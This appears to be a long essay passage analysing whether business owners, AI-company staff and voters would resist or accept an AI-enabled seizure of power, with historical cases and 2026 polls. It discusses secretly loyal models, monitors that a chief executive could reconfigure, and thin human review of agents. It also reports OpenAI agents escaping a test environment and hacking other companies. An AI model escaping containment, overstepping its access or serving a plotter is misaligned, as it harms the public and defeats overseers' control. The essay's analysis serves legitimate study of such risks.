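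Donating to Hitler did not give Fritz Thyssen power over him. Thyssen broke with the regime, fled in 1939, lost his property and later spent time in concentration camps. The government wanted Hugo Junkers's aircraft company for rearmament, and in 1933 it made him hand over his patents and control of the company by threatening to try him for treason. Few businessmen considered resisting the regime.

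### Why some owners act early

Suppose a company is worth 100, and being a known friend of a plotter would add 7 if the plot succeeds and subtract 20 if it fails. An owner who has to commit beforehand should do so only if the plot has more than a 74 per cent chance of success. If the new ruler will accept new friends a week later on the same terms, waiting is better whatever the chance.

Owners who are already losing their property face a different choice, because they can gain more than they risk by backing a takeover. Suppose a company is worth 100, the present government is about to take half of it, and a successful takeover would prevent that. If the owner's support raises the chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, it saves the owner 15 on average, against an expected loss of 8 from the risk of failure.

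Several foreign companies were in roughly this position during the Cold War. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), Dube, Kaplan and Naidu studied Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile, where the CIA tried to overthrow governments that had taken or threatened foreign property. They used declassified documents to find the dates when officials secretly approved a coup or called one off, then looked at the affected companies' share prices.

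Someone with inside information was evidently buying shares after officials secretly approved a coup. In the four days from an approval, shares in a company that had lost all its assets would have risen by about 9 per cent more than expected. The average company had lost assets worth about 18 per cent of its market value, so its extra gain was less than 2 per cent. Prices showed no upward trend before the approvals, and they fell when officials called a coup off. In the successful coups, the secret approvals accounted for about three times as much of the gain as the coups themselves.

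Dube and colleagues could not identify the buyers or show that the companies' interests led to the coups. But there is some evidence that companies encouraged the coups. A CIA officer who worked on the Iranian coup wrote that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had proposed the first plan for it. In Chile, the American telecommunications company ITT offered the CIA $1 million to help get rid of President Allende.

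The statistical results for Chile are weak. The secret approvals had no clear effect on share prices, and shares in a fully nationalized company would have gained about 6 per cent on the day of the coup. Chilean business owners had much more at stake than most of these foreign shareholders.

### Chile, 1970 to 1973

Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 on a promise to nationalize the mines, the banks and many large companies. Marginal Revolution's *Allende, Pinochet, and the stock market* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study by Daniele Girardi and Samuel Bowles, which reports that share prices in Santiago halved after his election and rose by 80 per cent with the coup of September 1973. Those two changes alone would have returned prices to 90 per cent of their earlier level. Even an investor who hated the generals would have paid more for a factory that the new government would not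 confiscate, so a scholar quoted by the Santa Fe Institute goes too far in seeing these prices as a sign of the elite's "taste for dictatorship".

Owners' actions are better evidence. The October 1972 strike in Chile began in the southern province of Aysén, where the government planned a state trucking agency. According to *Chile*, a collection of articles about the Allende years, most members of the truck owners' guild had only one or two trucks and feared that the agency would get new vehicles and spare parts first. Bus and taxi drivers, dentists and nurses also stopped work, and the main employers' associations supported them. Allende brought the army commander, General Carlos Prats, into the cabinet as interior minister, one of the most important jobs in the government, and Prats negotiated an end to the strike in early November. The strikers won very few concessions. According to observers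 cited in NZPA-Reuter's *Chile's costly strike over*, the terms were almost identical to those Allende had offered two days after the strike began.

The truckers struck again on 26 July 1973 and stayed out until the coup on 11 September. This strike did more damage than the October one because suppliers had not rebuilt their stocks, and prices had more than quadrupled in a year. TIME's *Chile* reports that when a correspondent asked a group of strikers where the money for their steak and wine had come from, they laughed and said the CIA. The CIA denied it. A US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the CIA had funded business groups that supported the strikers.

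Foreign money probably helped keep the strikes going, but people who owned one truck or a small shop had their own reasons to join. They were much more useful to the plotters than investors who merely hoped for a coup. The strikes emptied the shops and added to the disorder that the generals gave as their reason for taking over. But the strikers could not overthrow Allende themselves or hold the generals to any promise afterwards.

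Some of the people who gained most had not taken part in the seizure of power. The junta returned many companies to their owners and sold others. González, Prem and Urzúa (2020) found in *The Privatization Origins of Political Corporations* that buyers with political connections bought some state companies for less than they were worth. These companies benefited financially from the dictatorship, and when democracy returned, they financed political campaigns and formed connections with the new government.

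Other owners did badly. The junta's economists cut tariffs steeply, and many manufacturers who had relied on protection from imports went bankrupt. During the crisis of 1982 and 1983, the government took over failing banks, and two of the country's largest business groups collapsed. In June 1983 the truck owners' confederation joined a strike against Pinochet. *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (Escalante 2022) compares Chile's income per head with a weighted average of similar countries and finds that it lagged far behind for at least fifteen years after the coup.

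### Russia after 2000

Russia's richest businessmen lost their independence to Vladimir Putin, whom some of them had helped into office. In the mid-1990s a few bankers acquired oil and metals companies cheaply from the state, then financed Boris Yeltsin's re-election. In 1999 the television channel that Boris Berezovsky controlled campaigned for Putin's allies and attacked his rivals. Putin became president the next year, and by early 2001 Berezovsky had left the country and given up his stake in the channel.

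Russian prosecutors jailed Vladimir Gusinsky, whose television channel had criticized Putin, in June 2000. They dropped the charges after he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-dominated gas company. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used his detention as part of a commercial bargain.

In July 2000 Putin met about twenty leading businessmen. By most accounts, he offered to leave their property alone if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos and the richest man in Russia, kept funding opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003. The state then demanded enormous back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its largest production unit, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft.

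Other owners had good reason to fear the same treatment, but they didn't resist together. Three weeks after the arrest, the audience at the main business lobby's congress applauded Putin when he spoke. Almost every large fortune came from a privatization that a prosecutor could challenge, so any owner who objected might be next. The public resented these fortunes and was unlikely to defend them. Some owners could also hope to buy what others lost.

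Even owners who had kept to the bargain for years could still lose their assets. In 2025 the Moscow law firm NSP estimated that the Russian state had taken over assets worth 3.9 trillion roubles (about $50 billion) in three years, Reuters reported. By then the owners had no independent television, courts or opposition parties to turn to.

A ruler who seizes an oilfield can hire other people to pump the oil. An AI company might be harder to seize intact, because its researchers could leave. But someone who seized the trained models and data centres might already have enough to take power.

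### What technology owners have done so far

Founders of technology companies were once unlikely to support a strongman. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 of them for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most were Democrats who supported redistribution and were liberal on social issues and trade. They differed from other Democrats in opposing regulation, especially of how companies treat their workers. In economic theories, the rich back coups to avoid redistribution, a motive that is weaker in people who accept higher taxes. But the founders' dislike of regulation could still make them tolerate a leader who dismantled the agencies that supervise them. The survey dates from 2017, before the current AI companies became important, and covered founders of many kinds of technology company.

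Some technology owners have since moved closer to the Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then led his cost-cutting programme. In June 2025 the two men quarrelled, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Tesla's shares fell by 14 per cent in a day. The two later reconciled. Musk's spending had not protected him from the threat, though courts and Congress can obstruct a president who tries to carry out such a threat.

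AI companies and their owners have also spent money on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who oppose strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Both sides are trying to influence elected legislatures, which suggests they expect legislatures to keep their power for now. But the sums are small for such companies, and an owner could easily pay for lobbying while preparing to back a seizure.

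Government contracts also tie AI companies to the state. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, that was less than 2 per cent of the more than $10 billion it took in that year. A company can afford to lose that much, but it would struggle more if the government tried to drive away its other customers. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in early 2026, the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. As with Ukraine's drone makers, one supplier's refusal has little effect if the government can quickly find another.

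On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Signing it does not imply that a company would help the president break the law. The company might have wanted the safeguards, hoped to avoid stricter laws, or not wanted to be the only one to refuse him.

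The accord could make a later seizure harder or easier. Auditors who could really inspect the models might discover a secret loyalty. But Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord, and an overseer who answers to the president could give him another way to pressure the companies.

### Which owners would have most to gain

Owners' interests would depend on what they own and who was leading the seizure. The table gives possible motives, inferred from the cases above.

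| Kind of owner | Reason to go along | Reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Becoming the new regime's only supplier | The ruler could take the company |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Very large orders | Loss of foreign customers and suppliers |
| Defence contractors | Dependence on one government buyer | An AI developer's weapons could replace theirs |
| Firms that depend on AI | Fear of losing access to it | The ruler could overcharge them or cut them off |
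| Firms that AI threatens | A head of government might protect them | A victorious AI developer could put them out of business |
| Diversified investors | Gains on AI shares | Losses on most other shares |

AI developers are the most likely early sponsors of a seizure, because one of their chief executives could be leading it. In a developer-led seizure, the company's other shareholders would be in a much weaker position, since a chief executive who could ignore the courts could also ignore them. Rival developers could expect to lose everything. A state-led seizure might tempt every developer to compete to be the favoured supplier, but the winner would be safe only until the ruler no longer needed it, as is true of the ruler's other allies.

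Chip and cloud companies would be harder to replace, which gives them more bargaining power than most companies, but governments can put pressure on them too. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign, and about two weeks later the US government agreed to take a stake of roughly 10 per cent in the company. That same month Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Both companies were dealing with an elected government and remained in private hands, but neither resisted, and a ruler with fewer legal limits could demand more. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also own large stakes in AI developers, so cutting off a developer that was seizing power would destroy part of their own investment.

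Ferguson and Voth found that German companies in industries useful to the armed forces were more likely to have Nazi ties. Defence contractors today have a similar reason to stay close to whoever controls the military budget. But makers of crewed aircraft and ships might object to a takeover by an AI company that builds its own drones, even if they would have accepted one led by a general.

Banks, retailers and hospitals that run on somebody else's AI would probably wait before taking sides, because they would need the service to continue and few could replace it quickly. Publishers and software firms that expect AI to ruin them are most like Chile's truck owners, because they might lose their businesses even without a seizure. They would have strong reason to fight a seizure led by an AI developer, but they could become early supporters of one led by the state if the head of government promised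 to restrain the AI companies.

Diversified investors, such as pension funds, have the least to gain. If AI companies make up a tenth of a fund and a seizure raises their value by 50 per cent, the fund still loses money once its other holdings fall by more than about 6 per cent. When Hitler took power in 1933, companies connected to the Nazi party accounted for 93 per cent of the rise in the Berlin stock market's value between January and March. By June the German index had risen 12 per cent since mid-January, about as much as the London and Paris indices, so Hitler's rise had brought diversified investors no particular gain.

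Investors such as pension funds could do little to stop a seizure. If a pension fund sells its shares in a company that is helping a plotter, another investor owns them and the company keeps its data centres. Refusing to lend would hurt more, but only if the company or the new government needed to borrow.

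## Whether the staff of AI companies would follow their leaders

Engineers who object to what their AI company is doing can refuse the work, lock an account or call a reporter, whereas a pension fund that objects can sell its shares. A chief executive who wanted to seize power would need many of these engineers, and a head of government who relied on the company's models would need some of them too.

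### What staff could withhold

Staff can resist by withholding their expertise, since much of the knowledge needed to train a leading model has never been written down. But a plotter who already had a capable model might not need a better one. Running a model, adapting it to new orders and removing its safeguards takes fewer people than training one, and many of them are infrastructure and security engineers who are little known outside the company.

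Some of these engineers also hold the credentials to copy or alter a model, or have to approve changes that a colleague makes. One refusal could delay a plot, though a chief executive can give the credentials to somebody else, much as China's leaders replaced General Xu in 1989.

A plotter would find it hardest to keep staff silent, because a single person could reveal the plot. An AI system's secret loyalty to the plotter would be useless if an engineer told a legislator about it in time.

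Refusing to follow leaders is hard, partly because many employees hold most of their wealth in company shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise never to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after Vox reported on it, and he kept them.

Staff tend to choose a company whose leaders they agree with, and those who stop agreeing often leave. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and later founded Anthropic. Departures like these can create a strong rival, but they also leave fewer people at the original company who would object to its leaders' later decisions.

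Belief in the company's mission could lead staff to resist a seizure of power or to support it. Someone who joined to make AI safe might be the first to expose a plot, but might also help if the chief executive argued that a rival company or a foreign government was about to do something worse. Braley and colleagues found that voters who feared their opponents would cheat were more willing to break the rules themselves, and the same may be true of engineers.

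### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When employees found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building weapons.

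The signers were only about 5 per cent of the workforce, but an even smaller group had a noticeable effect. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for secret military work, and that the company postponed it.

Google employees' victory over Project Maven did not end the project, because Palantir and other contractors took over the work. The victory didn't last at Google either. The company dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it dropped its promise not to build weapons in February 2025.

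Maven was legal, and a plan to seize power would presumably offend far more than 5 per cent of the staff. But Google's employees knew what the project was and had months to organize. They were also asking a company that took in more than $100 billion a year to give up a small contract. A chief executive who was seizing power would have much more to lose by giving in.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's staff used a similar threat to protect their leader. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday night more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new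 board.

Staff had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Signing also carried little risk, since Microsoft had offered to hire everyone who left. Business Insider later reported that few of them wanted to work there and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Many employees also admired Altman or were angry that the board would not explain itself. Since all of these motives gave people reason to sign, we cannot infer from the number of signatures how many would have signed without money at stake.

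The letter worked much as coups do in Singh's account. As more people signed, those who had not could see that holding out would probably achieve nothing and might leave them in a nearly empty company.

The OpenAI case is the most worrying one for a developer-led seizure. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but the staff made that power useless in a weekend. If a board discovered a plot, most employees might side with the chief executive, at least until the board could prove it. However, OpenAI's directors had not accused Altman of a crime, and they gave staff almost no reason to act against their financial interests and loyalties. Directors would be in a much stronger position if they could publish code showing that an AI had been made secretly loyal to the chief executive.

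### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over orders from the state. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", which meant dropping Anthropic's limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

When negotiations failed, the Department of War (DoW, the administration's name for the Defense Department) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before. The department relied on two statutes, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed.

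In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures under one statute in March. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for speaking in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The company won there again in August. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering a further appeal.

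The majority of the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorized, though the court did not question Anthropic's motives. Commanders have a legitimate reason to worry, since a system that stops working in battle could get people killed. But a developer needs the same ability to build in limits that a customer cannot override in order to make a model that refuses illegal orders. The ruling lets the Pentagon treat that ability as a security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason not to build in such limits.

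Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side, signing an open letter that urged their own leaders to hold to the same two limits. More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the company's own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI soon amended the agreement to restrict domestic surveillance further, but did not withdraw from it. Pressure from staff may have helped improve the terms, although customers and the press were also criticizing the company.

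Anthropic's employees did not have to choose between their leader and their principles, because Amodei himself refused the Pentagon. The Pentagon also did not openly ask anyone to break the law. In a self-coup, the president's lawyers would say his or her orders were lawful, and engineers who had agreed to support all lawful purposes would have to decide whether to believe the lawyers. The soldiers flying to South Korea's National Assembly faced the same problem, and many had only the flight to consider it.

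### Asking the government for a brake

In July 2026, staff at rival companies acted together with their leaders' approval. When a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed, including Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

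OpenAI also supported the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A week earlier, it had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

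An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that the chief executive has already signed, so the signatures are almost no evidence of who would defy that executive. They do make it easier for worried employees at rival companies to find each other. An engineer who suspected a plot might now know someone at another company with the skill to check the evidence.

The request could also help a plotter if it succeeded. To slow AI development, a government would need some control over the companies' computing capacity. A head of government who held that control alone could use it to favour an obedient company and hold back the others. The signers asked for an international effort, which would make such abuse harder.

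### What the law protects

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter about confidentiality agreements. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports their complaint that these agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks their employers were creating. The law has improved since then, although none of the main protections was written with a seizure of power in mind:

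| Law | Whom it protects | Weakness in a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company | Its definition of catastrophic risk covers mass-casualty weapons and AI acting without human oversight, but may not cover AI that obeys a human plotter |
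| California's general labour law | Employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or a superior, or who refuse to take part in it | It offers little to someone who goes to a reporter |
| US law on defence contractors | Contractors' staff who report abuse of authority or lawbreaking on a defence contract to Congress, inspectors general and some others | It leaves out the activities of intelligence agencies |
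| EU whistleblower directive (extended to the AI Act in August 2026) | Workers, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act | The AI Act exempts purely military systems, and most leading developers are American |

California's general labour law may be the most useful, because it protects employees who refuse orders as well as those who speak out, and does not require them to show that the harm would be catastrophic. An engineer would still need to reasonably believe that the order was illegal, and a plotter could make this harder by splitting the work so that no single task looked unlawful. This may already happen when police forces share surveillance systems.

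Where an employee could safely report a plot would depend on who was leading it. A federal agency might stop a chief executive, but if the president were leading the plot, the agency could be under his control. The employee could then turn to California's attorney general or opposition members of Congress, who do not work for the president. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports, but this would be of limited use if a plotting chief executive had chosen the people who read them.

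These laws mostly offer compensation or reinstatement after the fact, and the courts are slow. Anthropic, which has far more money than any employee, spent more than six months in court and got conflicting rulings. A right to sue would do little to reassure an employee who expected the plotter to control the courts by the time the case was heard. The protections are likely to help more early on, when an employee has noticed something odd and is deciding whether to ask about it.

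Outside evaluators could notice some things that employees are afraid to report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But access is of limited use without permission to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but a company hiding a plot could give the same reason.

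### When AI does the research

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because a company without researchers was worth very little. That may not stay true for long. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, as of August. The figure had been below 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

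Here, "leads" means AL4, the second-highest level of a scale by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic found none at AL5. It made these estimates by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records, so they are fairly rough.

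The work that Claude leads at Anthropic still needs human supervisors, so one can't conclude that the company could lose a quarter of its staff without disruption. A complete walkout would stop that work unless the company let the agents run alone. But one supervisor may be able to direct many agents, in which case a chief executive would need only a few supervisors to stay.

These supervisors also see very little of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors check every action before it happens and block about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This is a sensible way to search for misbehaving agents, but it would be poor at catching a misbehaving chief executive who could change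 what the monitors check for, because agents obeying the new instructions would appear to be working normally.

Some human expertise remains hard to replace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. If so, senior researchers will keep their leverage longest. They also tend to own the most shares and be closest to the chief executive, which makes them less likely to use that leverage against him.

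Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, according to The Decoder. If each person who knows about a plot independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, exposure is almost certain when 1,000 people know, about 63 per cent likely when 100 know, and about 10 per cent likely when only 10 know. The real chance would probably be lower in the smaller company, because a plotter cutting staff could choose whom to keep.

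Human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026. A company that wants to move faster has a reason to let AI do more of the reviewing, but a human reviewer might ask why a model has been given a strange instruction. While the company still needs most of its employees, they will find it easier to get a rule that no one person can approve shifting more of the reviewing to AI.

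## Whether the public would accept or oppose a seizure

Most people could not alter an AI model or delay a helicopter, and a plotter would not ask them for help. He would mainly need them to keep working, to pay their taxes and not to protest, which they could do even if they disliked him.

Pollsters do not appear to have asked people anywhere how they would respond to an AI-enabled seizure of power. They have asked about four related things: AI as a product, the companies that make it, rule by a strong leader, and decisions by AI instead of politicians. A person's answer to one of these is a poor guide to their answers to the others. For example, someone who refuses to use a chatbot may still want a president to ignore the courts. Most Americans now say AI is bad for society, but this is weak evidence that they would oppose someone who used it to take power.

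### AI and the companies that make it

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. They split evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Those under 30 were the most negative, with 65 per cent calling AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

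The answers depend a good deal on the options people get. When Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February, only 40 per cent expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Another 31 per cent expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 13 per cent were not sure (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Almost nobody was undecided on ABC's question. Opinion may also have worsened between February and October, but these two polls can't show by how much.

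Many people use AI despite disliking it. About half the adults in Pew's survey used chatbots, so a ruler who controlled these services could expect many critics of AI to keep relying on them.

People in some other countries are much more positive about AI. In a survey published by the public relations firm Edelman in November 2025, 87 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67 per cent in Brazil, 39 per cent in Germany and 32 per cent in the United States. But trust in AI may have little to do with trust in whoever commands it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which uses a survey of 9,000 people in China, the United States and seven other countries, considers whether people judge military AI mainly by their views on military power rather than on AI.

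In Pew's survey, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who lacked confidence in the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. The presidency had changed parties in between, so many people were probably judging the president as much as the regulators.

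Other polls suggest that a company trying to take power would be unpopular from the start. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* finds that voters now fear large technology companies more than big government, though Republicans are split.

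People may side with a company against the government. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 1,976 adults taken on 25 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In the poll, 53 per cent said AI companies should be free to forbid some uses of their technology, such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only 29 per cent wanted to make companies give the military full access.

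Democrats are more worried than Republicans on most of these questions, but many Republicans share their concerns. The table adds results from two other polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September, grouped by their 2024 vote.

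| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | ABC News | 63% | 47% |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Gottfried and colleagues | 65% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Gottfried and colleagues | 74% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% |
| Companies may forbid some uses of their AI | ITIF | 58% | 43% |
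| AI development should pause | The Blaze | 58% | 44% |

These views would mostly hurt a company's chief executive who tried to seize power, but they could help a head of government. In an Associated Press poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A president who took over the AI companies could say he was doing that. People might not believe him, since 67 per cent in the same poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

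### Strong leaders and AI lawmakers

In 2023 Pew asked people in 24 countries about a system in which a strong leader makes decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. In the median country, 26 per cent thought this would be a good way to govern. The share was about a quarter in the United States, half in Mexico and two thirds in India. In many of the countries, support was higher among people with less education or lower incomes.

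People answer differently when a survey question names the leader. In early 2025 the Public Religion Research Institute asked Americans to choose between two descriptions of Trump. Fifty-two per cent described him as a dangerous dictator whose power should be limited, and 44 per cent as a strong leader who should get the power he needs. About eight in ten Republicans and a large majority of white evangelical Protestants chose "strong leader". An abstract question therefore probably understates how many people would accept their own party's leader taking more power, which fits Graham and Svolik's findings.

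The poll question closest to an AI-enabled seizure was put to 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 in the autumn of 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports that 41 per cent would take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed. Men were more willing than women, by 46 to 37 per cent. More than a third of the sample would let AI control the world's largest militaries if the purpose was to reduce deaths from war.

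I would treat these figures with caution. The question on lawmakers, which The Washington Times (2025) quotes, begins "If AI continues to improve", so people may have imagined a wiser system than any that exists. It also omits who would control the system. Some respondents answered online, and online surveys of young people can attract careless or joking answers. When Pew tested online volunteers in 2022, 12 per cent of those under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

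Still, earlier research had similar results. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI. About half of Europeans were in favour, including 66 per cent in Spain, and younger adults were more supportive than older ones. In China 75 per cent were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans and 69 per cent of Britons were against. The survey came out before ChatGPT, so few respondents had used anything like today's systems.

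Young Americans are the most likely to call AI bad for society, yet they are also fairly open to letting it govern. Contempt for politicians might explain this. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that sponsored the 2025 poll, thinks many young people see existing institutions as so broken that AI could hardly be worse. Among adults of all ages in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, only 24 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on how well government works.

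A plotter could exploit this contempt by presenting an AI system as a neutral replacement for corrupt politicians while keeping control of it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. Within months, prosecutors accused the heads of the state agency that had built Diella of rigging tenders.

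### Seven groups of American voters

In January 2026 the polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,029 registered voters for their opinions of companies in 13 industries. Its report, *The New Politics of American Business*, sorts the voters into seven groups with similar answers, so the groups reflect attitudes to business in general as well as to AI. The last column below gives the share of each group with a favourable view of AI companies minus the share with an unfavourable view. For all voters, the figure was −9.

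| Group | Share of voters | Margin in 2024 | View of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers (young, mostly male) | 13% | Trump +6 | +84 |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17% | Trump +50 | +56 |
| Center-Left Abundance | 12% | Harris +82 | −6 |
| Passive Youth (mostly female) | 18% | Harris +23 | −27 |
| Anti-Green Right (older, more rural) | 17% | Trump +56 | −33 |
| Industry Pragmatists (older, mostly female) | 12% | Harris +4 | −65 |
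| Old School Greens | 10% | Harris +50 | −91 |

The smallest group contains only about 100 people, so the figures are rough. Across the whole sample, women and people over 65 had especially low opinions of AI companies, while men and people with higher incomes viewed them more favorably. The result for older people is hard to reconcile with the ABC poll, in which the young were the most negative. The questions in the two polls differed and were asked nine months apart, and people may judge an industry differently from its effect on society.

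An article in City Journal describes how these groups could form a majority in favour of adopting AI. The plan is to start with the two groups at the top of the table, who make up 30 per cent of voters, add the Center-Left Abundance group and then try to win over some of the Passive Youth.

That coalition would probably split in a seizure. The Center-Left Abundance group hardly minds AI companies, but it voted for Kamala Harris by 82 points and would presumably resist a Republican president who used AI to stay in office. The Anti-Green Right dislikes AI companies but voted heavily for Trump, so many of its members might accept a takeover by him, especially if he claimed to be restraining the companies. In a state-led seizure, I expect people's votes would predict their reactions better than their views of AI companies would.

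Job losses from AI could make Democrats and Republicans disagree more about it. In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that these losses would push Democrats towards opposing the technology. AI threatens office jobs more than manual ones, and junior jobs more than senior ones, so it especially threatens young city-dwellers, who tend to vote Democratic. Attacking AI companies also suits the Democrats who already campaign against big corporations.

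Leicht thinks Republicans would find it harder to turn against AI. They have been in government while it spread, have allied themselves with technology executives, and would risk losing those executives' donations. They could also tell voters that building data centres creates manual jobs, and that most of the people losing work are professionals in Democratic cities.

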